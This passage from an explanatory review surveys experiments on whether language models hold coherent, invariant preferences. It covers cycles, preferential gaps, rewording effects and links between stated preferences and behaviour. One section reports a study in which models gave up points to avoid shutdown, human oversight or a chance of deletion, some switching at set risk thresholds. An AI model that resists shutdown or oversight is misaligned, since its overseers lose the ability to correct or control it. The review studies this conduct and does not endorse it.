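| Experiment | Models kept | Correlation of cycle rate with capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 of 20 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| GDPval tasks | 13 of 20 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The Quora trend mostly remains, although a correlation based only on the models' ranks weakens to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. GDPval no longer has a clear trend, but there could still be one, because with so few models the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.25 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.35.

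Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the unfiltered results more representative, because choices in a cycle are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent ranking. This is a fair point about behavior, since someone who relies on a model to pick between two tasks gets an arbitrary answer either way. But the filtered results are the better guide to whether more capable models rank the tasks themselves more consistently, and these results suggest that much of the apparent gain in coherence on GDPval was a decline in position bias.

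Reasoning may explain some of that decline. On the Quora questions, models that reason before answering had less than half the average position bias of models that don't, and on GDPval they had about a quarter as much. The six models with the lowest capability scores all answered without reasoning, and the six with the highest all used some form of it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of general capability from the effect of giving a model time to compare the options.

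### One noisy ranking or several rankings?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes that a model has several rankings, each internally consistent, and that different ones govern its choices on different occasions. This is an alternative to the explanation considered so far, that a cycle comes from a mistake about a single ranking. Three voters with transitive preferences can produce a cycle by majority vote, and a model trained on text by millions of people might produce cycles in a similar way.

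The two explanations predict different effects from repeating the questions. In the mixture of three equally likely rankings of the cities, each majority in the cycle is two to one. If the model draws a new ranking for every answer, a third of its triples will be cycles, more than coin flips would produce. Asking each question more times and taking the majority answer raises that share, because the mixture's majorities form a cycle. If the model instead has one ranking with ordinary noise, repetition makes the cycles disappear.

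The study tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life.

The researchers first tested whether one noisy ranking could explain the answers. If every option has a single score and the noise is the same for all of them, choice probabilities must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if Cardiff beats Bangkok 70% of the time and Bangkok beats Amsterdam 80% of the time, Cardiff must beat Amsterdam at least 80% of the time, because the gap between their scores is at least as large as either of the other gaps. The researchers compared the average shortfall from this rule with the shortfall in 1,000 simulated datasets, in which one ranking produced all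 the choices and only sampling error could break the rule.

The real shortfall was larger for every model on every task, even among answers to the same wording with the options in the same order. The typical excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B when comparing cities and 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B when choosing whom to sacrifice.

This rules out a single ranking with equal noise for every option, but not every model with a single ranking. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each option its own variance. Suppose Cardiff has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while Bangkok and Amsterdam have means of 0.9 and 0 and very little noise. Bangkok then beats Amsterdam almost always and Cardiff beats Bangkok 54% of the time, but Cardiff beats Amsterdam only 84% of the time. These choices break the rule even though they come from a single ranking.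 However, no Thurstonian model can produce cycles among majority choices. The study gives an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B, which would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture model in which each answer begins with a random draw of one of up to five rankings. The chooser then either follows that ranking, with some noise, or picks one of the two options at random. The number of rankings needed to fit the data seemed to range from one to almost five, depending on the AI model and the task. To check that the extra rankings weren't just fitting noise, the researchers held back all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted these answers at least as well as a single ranking did,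 with the largest gains on the questions about half-lives and whom to sacrifice.

Better prediction shows that the answers contain structure that one ranking misses, but it doesn't show that this structure consists of several rankings. One of the study's results suggests that it sometimes doesn't. When Gemma 4 31B chose whom to sacrifice, the mixture needed only one ranking, yet the first test had rejected a single ranking with equal noise. Something other than a mixture of rankings must have caused that rejection.

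A ranking also doesn't have to represent a set of values. On city populations, where there is a right answer, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three rankings. Two of them put Denver third among the 50 cities, and the one it used most put Denver 41st. This looks more like confusion about Denver than two points of view.

The moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected are stronger evidence against mixtures. They tested 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity level and presentation order. In 36 sets the majority choices followed a single order, but only 13 sets could have come from any mixture of transitive rankings. Majority choices can follow a single order even when no mixture could produce the percentages behind them. If a model picks Cardiff over Bangkok 90% of the time, Bangkok over Amsterdam 90% of the time, and Cardiff over Amsterdam 60% of the time, its majority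 choices are transitive. But any mixture that matched the first two percentages would have to put Cardiff above Amsterdam in at least 80% of its rankings.

This also applies to the five-ranking model, because its noisy rankings and coin flips are themselves mixtures of rankings, so it could not have fitted the other 47 sets exactly. However, the two studies used different models and questions, and Wasson and colleagues took each choice from the first token, before any reasoning. Mixtures may describe some models on some tasks but not others.

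The latent-orderings study notes that the noise may instead be correlated across options. If whatever raises the value of Cardiff on one occasion also tends to raise that of Bangkok, the resulting choice probabilities can resemble those of a mixture of rankings. Choice probabilities for separate pairs may never distinguish the two explanations, because each answer comes from a new conversation and the ranking behind it, if there is one, can't be observed. A researcher could ask about all three pairs in one conversation. If the model uses a single ranking throughout, cycles should be rare within conversations even when the majority choices across conversations form a cycle. But the earlier answers would then be part of the model's input, and cycles might be rare only because those answers influence the later ones.

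## Does a model that will not choose lack a preference, or is it indifferent?

Researchers who calculate a cycle rate assume that every pair has a winner. But suppose a model picks Cardiff over Bangkok in 10 of 20 answers. It may be indifferent, valuing the two trips equally, or it may have a preferential gap and not rank them at all. Its answers may also be noisy, with the model strongly favoring Cardiff in half of its conversations and Bangkok in the other half. Or the tie may come from a position bias that cancels out when researchers average over both orders of the options.

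The difference between indifference and a gap in preferences matters because a utility function can represent only indifference. It gives two options equal numbers if the agent is indifferent and unequal numbers if the agent prefers one, so no single utility function fits an agent with gaps.

Forced choice hides the difference between lacking a preference and being indifferent, and a scoring rule can hide it even when the model refuses to choose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to thousands of forced choices per model and subject area, and counted each reply that didn't name an option as half a vote for each option. A model that always declined to choose would get the same score as an indifferent one.

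Mazeika and colleagues suggest that a model with position bias, which answers "A" whichever option carries that letter, is expressing indifference in a format that doesn't allow it. Their evidence is that utilities fit the choices much better after averaging over both orders of the options, which turns such answers into an even split. But averaging should also improve the fit if the model lacks a preference rather than being indifferent, or if a habit of answering "A" overrides its weak preferences.

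The paper's own example fits indifference poorly. GPT-4o consistently answered "A" on intermediate trade-offs, where it had no strong preference. If one option gradually improves while the other stays fixed, a chooser should be indifferent at only one point. If a model answers "A" across a range of trade-offs, its answers don't reflect improvements that should settle the choice.

### Two measures called completeness

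Mazeika and colleagues define completeness in the standard way, so that indifference counts as complete. But their proxy for completeness is the average confidence of a model's choices, and they describe a rise in confidence as the model becoming less indifferent. A model that was indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but close to the minimum confidence. A model that did not rank any two outcomes, even as equal, would score 100% if it always chose whichever came first alphabetically. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that decisive answers could still be random arrangements.

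*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which asked models to choose between investments, uses a different measure. Its completeness index is the probability that the model's answer is one of the permitted labels:

C = Σ P(i),

where the sum runs over the labels i on the menu. If a model gives "A" a probability of 49%, "B" 49% and all other tokens 2%, the index is 0.98. It would also be 0.98 if the model gave "A" 97% and "B" 1%. A reply that begins "I can't rank these" lowers the index, but so does one that begins "I prefer A".

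The index therefore measures whether a model keeps to the answer format. Researchers can raise it by changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. If the most probable token is a permitted label, a low enough temperature brings the index close to 1 without giving the model any new preferences.

### The sweetening test

Slightly improving one of the options can help distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will take whichever pot gets an eleventh, and will avoid one that loses a bill. But if the same person has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make them prefer it. Adding a million dollars probably would, so a gap can remain after a small improvement but close after a large enough one.

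This test comes from the small-improvement argument, which the philosopher Ronald de Sousa put forward in the 1970s and Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang later developed. Suppose that neither of two options, A and B, is better than the other, and that A+, an improved version of A, is not better than B either. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, because anything better than A would be. So A and B are not equally good.

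Philosophers disagree about how A and B are related. Raz took the pattern as the mark of incommensurability, while Chang argued that the options can still be comparable by being "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics reply that one option may be better even though the chooser can't tell which. The argument also assumes that indifference is transitive. If each cup of coffee in a series has one more grain of sugar than the last, someone who can't taste a single grain may be indifferent between each cup and the next, but not between the first and the thousandth.

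### Sweetening when choices are probabilities

A language model rarely gives the same answer every time, so the test has to work with probabilities. The logit model, a close relative of the Thurstonian model, gives each option one value v and predicts

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[v(x) − v(y)])).

Let A be Bangkok, B be Cardiff, and A+ be Bangkok with a free breakfast. Suppose the model splits 50/50 between A and B, and researchers have checked that neither order of presentation produces a strong preference. Then v(A) = v(B). Suppose the model also picks A+ over A 95% of the time, so v(A+) exceeds v(A) by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Since A and B have the same value, the model should also pick A+ over B 95% of the time.

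If the model picks A+ over B in only 11 of 20 answers (55%), simple indifference is unlikely to explain the result. If its true probability of picking A+ were 95% and its answers were independent, a result that low would happen about once in five million experiments.

That still doesn't establish a gap. A+ and A are the same trip except for the breakfast, so they are easy to compare. Comparing A+ with B means weighing Bangkok against Cardiff, and a model might value the two trips equally on average but weigh them erratically. In the Thurstonian formula, a 95% preference requires a difference in means of 1.64 times the noise in the comparison, and a 55% preference requires only 0.13 times. The same breakfast can produce both results if the noise is about 13 times larger in the comparison with Cardiff. The formula allows this because Cardiff can have a much larger variance than either version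 of Bangkok.

Researchers could check this by sweetening Cardiff as well. If Cardiff with breakfast beats plain Cardiff 95% of the time but beats plain Bangkok only 55% of the time, unequal variances can't explain the results for both cities. One result would require Cardiff to be far noisier than Bangkok, and the other would require the opposite.

But the two versions of each trip could still share noise. If whatever raises the value of Bangkok on one occasion also raises the value of Bangkok with breakfast, that noise cancels when the model compares them and remains when it compares either with Cardiff. Researchers could tell this apart from a gap by varying the size of the improvement. If the comparison is merely difficult, every improvement to Bangkok should raise the share of answers choosing it at least a little, and making the trip slightly worse should push that share below half.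 If there is a gap and the model picks arbitrarily within it, the share should stay level over a range of improvements and then climb. Reliably telling 55% from 50% would take about 800 independent answers per pair.

Researchers could also make the comparison easier by describing the trips in more detail or letting the model reason before it answers. If difficulty was the problem, the share for Bangkok with breakfast should rise from 55% toward 95%. That rise would be hard to interpret, because reflection can also close a real gap in the model's preferences. If the share stayed near 55%, that would be evidence that difficulty was not the problem.

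### Ladders of improvements

The largest experiment of this kind is in *Incoherent Values?*, from the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory Lab (MINT). The researchers looked for cycles in which a model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+, where A+ is a better version of A. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After people revised the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them, 100 of 146 remained.

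In one ladder, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. The researchers compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking each question ten times in each order. Comparing a ladder with one fixed statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one for each step, and a model passes if the curve never falls as the outcome improves. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between steps on the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. The win rate for happiness fell twice, once when the happiness rose from mild to ordinary and again at the top step.

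Models nearly always ranked the steps correctly when they compared them directly, with an average accuracy of 97.3%. Yet only 59.5% of the curves passed, averaged over 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training beyond predicting text, passed 10.1%. Reasoning made a large difference for some models:

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
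|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate of every GPT-5.4 model but lowered that of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models did not reliably pass more often. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 passed with reasoning.

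These figures make the choices look more disorderly than they are, because a curve fails if any of its six steps goes down. If the steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that each one held about 92% of the time. The best-fitting curve that moves in only one direction also accounted for 93% of the variation in win rates on average. A fall doesn't have to create a cycle either, because it reverses the majority choice only if it crosses 50%. If a model picks one option over the alligator in all 20 answers and the next option up in 19, the curve fails even though the model clearly prefers both options to the alligator.

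The sampling method adds to the problem. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the model always picks the most probable token, and asking again in the same order mostly returns the same answer. A drop in the underlying probability from 51% to 49% can then look like a drop from 100% to zero. The researchers argue that the models were decisive on the grounds that win rates were usually near 0 or 1, but temperature 0 would produce such win rates even for a model that gave the two options nearly even probabilities.

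They also argue that random noise can't explain the failures, because the failures were concentrated in certain subjects. Without reasoning, models passed 38% of curves about personal freedom and 68% of those about life and species. But these categories contain only three and four ladders, and religion, where models also did badly, contains one. Noise also wouldn't affect all subjects equally, since it has the most effect where options are close in value.

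The test can also barely detect preferential gaps, because a flat curve passes, so a model that ignored every improvement would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%. Its average win rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top, although it ordered the steps correctly 98.2% of the time when comparing them directly.

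That combination resembles a failed sweetening test, but a flat curve near 0% or 100% has a simpler explanation. A model that would always save the alligator has a clear preference, and greater happiness need not change it. The informative curves start near 50% in both orders. If they also stayed near 50% at the higher steps, that would be evidence of gaps, or at least of comparisons much harder than the ones within a ladder.

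Fitting utilities can hide these reversals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, saving more members of the same religion, species or country almost always had a higher fitted utility than saving fewer, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. This is consistent with the ladder results. The fit combines many comparisons, which can include direct ones between larger and smaller numbers, so an occasional reversal against an outside option has little effect on it.

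### Trading points against deletion

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) made an option worse in steps instead of improving it. Models played a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points, and the stated goal was to earn as many as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also had an unwelcome consequence for the model, such as shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. None of these consequences happened. They tested eight models and collected 50 answers at every level.

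Severity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. The researchers counted only five combinations (10.4%) as meaningfully coherent, of which one changed smoothly and four switched at a threshold. Another 17 showed what the researchers called weak trade-offs, and 26 showed none.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the clearest thresholds, at a deletion chance between 40% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.1 switched as soon as there was any chance of deletion. Both patterns fit a complete ranking of points against risk. A preferential gap might instead produce a range of risk levels where the model chose arbitrarily and a slight increase in risk made no difference, but the classification had no category for this pattern.

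The 10.4% figure is a poor estimate of how often models have coherent preferences. A model that takes the three points at every severity is following the prompt's instructions, and its choices fit a utility function that values only points. Mikaelson and colleagues classified such cases as "no trade-off". They also labelled some very strong trade-offs "weak". Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices shifted by 100 percentage points as capability restrictions became more severe, but the pattern counted as "unstable". The smooth and threshold categories require choices to move in one direction throughout, so one answer out of 50 can disqualify a model.

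A model might also avoid shutdown or restrictions only because they would prevent it from earning points later. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses hardly changed, which suggests that future points were not the reason for them. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that future points had influenced it, because the estimated effect shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16 and the researchers had collected 10 answers per level instead of 50.

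### Can a model recognize options that have no ranking?

A more direct approach would be to let models answer that two options cannot be ranked. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, show why such answers would need checking. They tested how well models reason about preferences supplied in the prompt, so their results concern logic rather than the models' own preferences.

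Some questions asked which of two bundles of items a person would prefer, given only that person's ranking of the individual items. If someone ranks four books, for example, we can't infer from the ranking whether they would rather have the first and fourth together or the second and third. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption.

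Other questions listed comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. Claude and Gemini often gave a ranking, or rejected the question as badly specified, when no chain of comparisons connected the two items. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B, by contrast, tended to stop searching too early and reported that items were incomparable when a chain did exist.

Hosseini and colleagues offered "not enough information to decide" as one of several answers to these questions. Gemini became better at recognizing unanswerable questions, but Claude also began choosing that answer when the comparisons did determine a ranking. Models could similarly overuse a "cannot be ranked" option added to a forced-choice experiment, so the experiment would need some pairs with an obvious winner to measure how often this happens.

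## Do a model's choices survive rewording, reordering and a change of setting?

Adding "cannot be ranked" to the list of answers changes the question, and may change a model's ranking too. A model's choice is invariant if it stays the same when only the wording, order or presentation changes. Invariance is separate from transitivity. Suppose a model ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam when asked which trip it "prefers", but reverses the order when asked which it would "pick". Its cycle rate is zero under both wordings, but predicting its answers to one question from its answers to the other would give the wrong result for every pair of cities.

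Researchers have tested models' choices by swapping the order of the options, rewording the question, adding an option that nobody should want, and asking for prices instead of choices. They have also checked whether models act on the preferences they state. This requires more than giving the same answer to different versions of a question, because choosing an outcome is different from working toward it.

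### Reordering the options and adding a worse one

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers calculated five indices besides the completeness index. Every model scored a perfect 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity. Monotonicity means choosing a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that is worse on both. Continuity means passing through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a fixed alternative to better than it.

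Among cases where a model chooses A over B and B over C, the transitivity index is the share in which it also chooses A over C. Random choices would score 0.5. Eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

The models did much worse on reflexivity, which the researchers tested by offering the same portfolio as both option A and option B. A model that ignores position and labels should give each letter half of the probability. The index is

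R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)],

so a 50/50 split scores 1, a 90/10 split scores 0.2, and a model that always answers "A" scores 0. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1.

The sixth index covers the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third portfolio, C, with a lower return and higher risk than both A and B. Nobody should want C, so it should not affect the odds of choosing A over B. If D is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the index is

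I = 2 / (1 + exp|D|).

Suppose a model picks A three times as often as B, and nine times as often once C is on the list. The odds have tripled, so |D| is ln 3 and the index is 0.5, although A is still the favorite. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. Six of the twelve models show the pattern:

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
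| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

The contrast is real, but the columns use different scales. The transitivity score depends only on which portfolio a model favors, and the researchers removed position bias before computing it. The scores for reflexivity and irrelevant alternatives depend on how far the odds shift, so both tend to fall as a model becomes more decisive. Llama 3.1 8B scored best on both and also had the weakest preferences. A one-point difference in fitted utility moved its log odds by 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4 31B.

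In the same paper, researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same, nearly neutral attitude to risk but to express it with different strengths. The irrelevant-alternatives index was 0.95 for the mildest copy, 0.86 for one twice as decisive, and 0.50 for one four times as decisive. Multiplying every log-odds shift by four would alone have lowered the index only from 0.95 to about 0.8, so the extra decisiveness also made the third option more disruptive. A low score for a strong model is therefore poor evidence that it ranks options less consistently than a weak one.

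The paper argues that failures of reflexivity have no economic consequence, since the investor gets the same portfolio whichever letter the model picks. That is true when the portfolios are identical, but an appendix reports results for seven open-weight models choosing between portfolios that differed. The researchers counted how often a model picked the same position in both orders, so that position decided the outcome. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs that the researchers had matched for utility. Position bias therefore affects only the decisions where an investor would need to know the model's preferences.

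Position bias grew in all four small models tested when they were asked to explain their reasoning before answering. Choosing between two equally good portfolios, Llama 3.1 8B favored one position by odds of about 1.2 to 1 when it answered directly and 14 to 1 when it explained its reasoning first. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, reasoning was associated with less position bias, but those models had been trained to reason.

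### Stable rankings and unstable magnitudes

Mazeika and colleagues reported that their models' rankings held up when they translated the questions into other languages or changed the syntax. The portfolio experiment also varied the wording, and its results were less reassuring. The researchers gave the seven open-weight models the original question, a terse, table-like version, and a version with synonyms such as "select" for "choose". Under every wording, the models always chose a portfolio that was better on both counts, and their transitivity index was at least 0.89.

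What changed was how much risk they would accept for a higher return. The researchers fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. For Ministral 3 8B, β was 0.0114 with the original wording and 0.0043 with the terse one. Take a choice between a 6% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 30%. The fitted functions predict that Ministral would take the riskier portfolio 40% of the time under the original wording and 56% under the terse one. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, so some models are much less sensitive to wording than others.

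Prices allow a more direct test of magnitudes. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a person's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Such judgments about what someone else wants matter because software agents increasingly make them for their users. In one question, the models had to state the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they saw two offers with listed prices and had to state how much the second offer's price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

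The answers to the two questions should agree. If v is the most the person would pay for an item and p its listed price, then the required price change between offers x and y is

Δ = [v(y) − p(y)] − [v(x) − p(x)].

Suppose a model answers that a traveler would pay up to $700 for a trip to Bangkok listed at $500, and up to $900 for a trip to Cardiff listed at $600. The traveler would gain $200 from Bangkok and $300 from Cardiff, so the price of Cardiff could rise by $100 before the traveler became indifferent. If the model answers $250 when asked directly for that rise, both methods favor Cardiff, but they differ by $150 on how much better it is. Expecting the two methods to match assumes that what an item is worth to people doesn't depend on how much money they have left, which is more plausible for a flight than for rent that takes up half of someone's income.

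Ford and colleagues collected 15 answers to each question and compared the two methods on 48 pairs of offers. The share of pairs with a statistically significant difference between the methods ranged from 41.7% for Qwen 3.6 27B to 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The methods clearly favored opposite offers in only 2.1% to 12.5% of pairs. For GPT-5.5, they gave different amounts in 40 of the 48 pairs and favored opposite offers in one.

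The share of significant differences is a bad way to rank the models, because noisy answers make a disagreement harder to detect. Qwen had the smallest share, yet its answers about hotels fit a single set of values worst. The best-fitting values missed by an average of 44.9% of the typical price, compared with 19.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. For flights and apartments, the errors were between 1.6% and 6.1% for all six models, which many applications could tolerate.

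The researchers also split one comparison into two, going from the first offer to an intermediate one and then to the second. The total from the two steps differed significantly from the models' direct answer in 6.2% to 68.8% of cases. This test uses only one type of question, so switching between question types can't explain all the disagreements.

A model's ranking can survive rewording, reordering and a change of setting because it contains little information about magnitudes. Values of $900, $700 and $200 put three trips in the same order as values of $500, $490 and $10, but imply very different prices. Rankings also look more stable when the options cover a wide range. Mazeika and colleagues used such varied outcomes that a change of wording would need a large effect to reverse the model's preference in most pairs.

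Even when the utilities from two wordings are highly correlated, outcomes with close utilities can switch order. If the two sets of utilities follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.95, the share of pairs that switch order is arccos(0.95)/π, or about 10%. With 500 outcomes, that would be more than 12,000 pairs.

### Abstract values and concrete cases

A model may rank honesty above loyalty in the abstract but choose loyalty to a friend over honesty in a particular case. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined how much the size of this mismatch depends on which answers a model is allowed to give. They took 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, and asked 24 models which value in each pair should take priority. They also gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas with two possible actions, such as one facing an AI system that monitors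 a clinical trial. A language model had identified the values behind each action, and each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action.

The researchers call the choices in the dilemmas "revealed preferences", but the choices affect no real patients, so they are stated preferences about concrete cases. Comparing them with the abstract answers still tests whether a ranking carries over to a new setting.

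For each model, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between its two orderings of the values, first with forced choice and then with "equal" and "depends" as extra answers. They left those neutral answers out when constructing the rankings. For the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, they also checked whether the match improved with capability:

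| Where the model could answer "equal" or "depends" | Match between the two rankings | Correlation of the match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varies widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Abstract questions only | Much closer for most models | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Near zero or negative for many | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

Llama 3.1 405B's correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when it could give neutral answers to the abstract questions, probably because forced choice had filled its ranking with arbitrary answers. In every model, at least 48.2% of the replies to the abstract questions were neutral, and in some models nearly all were.

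Many models answered "equal" or "depends" to most dilemmas, and a ranking built from the few remaining dilemmas is mostly noise, so the low correlations in the last row don't show that these models act against their values. "Depends" is often the right answer to a question like whether privacy matters more than protection, and it doesn't show that a model has a preferential gap. Establishing that would take a sweetening test.

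More capable models had a closer match under only one of the three protocols. The p-value for that result was 0.02, which narrowly misses the 0.017 threshold set by the usual correction for three tests. Someone who had used only one protocol could have concluded either that capability helps or that it makes no difference, depending on which one they chose.

### Reported priorities and actual decisions

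A model can also be wrong about its own trade-offs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models patient details in four simplified diagnosis tasks covering heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, the model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked for the probability that the patient had the condition.

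From the probabilities and decisions they worked out how costly the model seemed to consider each kind of mistake. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, a missed diagnosis costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.5. Ruling out the illness has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, diagnosing it costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and deferring costs 0.5, so a model with these priorities should defer. The researchers looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and they also asked the model what costs it would use. The table gives the share of decisions that each set of costs predicts:

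| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs had an advantage, because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions they were then used to predict. But the reported costs still did badly, given that random guesses among three possible actions would be right a third of the time. Asking about a particular patient instead of the task in general didn't reliably help. The reported costs mostly overstated how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm, compared with what the models' decisions implied.

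The last column also shows a failure of invariance. The researchers added to the prompt the probability that the model had given in another conversation, which gave no new information about the patient. The models became more decisive, whereas some had deferred almost every case under the original prompt. Their decisions were fairly orderly under each version of the prompt, but the costs that best explained them changed substantially.

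Stating the desired costs in the prompt usually moved the decisions in the right direction, though often too little or too far, and sometimes it moved them the wrong way. Mahajan and colleagues had even less success when they put a model's own ranking of the 16 values into its instructions and told it to follow that order. Its choices rarely matched its values any better, and in Claude models the match consistently got worse.

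### Do preferences affect what a model does?

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models from two companies. They ranked 72 entities by asking the models which of two had the more positive impact on the world, then looked for effects of these preferences in separate conversations. They did not disclose the companies or the type of entity.

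When a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to give it to, the models' advice closely followed their rankings, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused more often to advise on entities they ranked low. This is good evidence that the rankings survive a change of wording and setting. However, "Which has the most positive impact?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question, and a model can answer both without wanting the entity it recommends to get the money.

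Slama and colleagues tested motivation more directly by asking the models to answer reading-comprehension questions for a user who promised to donate the prize money. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they ranked high, but the effect was tiny. Accuracy for one of the two rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. One other model showed the opposite, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that involved web searches and hacking challenges, they found no effect in any model, but they had too little data to detect a small one.

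Extra effort makes little difference in reading comprehension, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used writing. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for a fictional competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. A panel of three language models then compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

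Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. They had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Yet the rankings were coherent by the usual test, since the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

The models could have written better essays. When the researchers added a plea for maximum effort to the prompt, the essays won 76.8% of comparisons. When they called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the essays won 61.2%. Larger gaps in utility between the two outcomes did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing.

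When the prize would fund something harmful, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated outcome, so the promised consequence could affect the quality of the writing. This is evidence against the possible objection that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and also to do good work for every user whatever the cause. The second kind of training could keep a preference from affecting effort without removing the preference.

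The experiment counts against the idea that a coherent ranking is enough to motivate a model, at least for these seven models, which did not include the most capable ones available. It doesn't rule out effects on other behavior. A preference could determine which task a model chooses, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, without affecting how well the model does it.

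## What do economists' rationality indices say about language models?

In most of the experiments so far, a model chose between two options. Economists who study consistency usually give someone a budget and the price of each good instead, and ask how much of each to buy. In each answer, the person chooses one bundle over everything else the budget could have bought, and an exact test can determine whether a set of such answers could all maximize the same utility function.

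### Revealed preference and GARP

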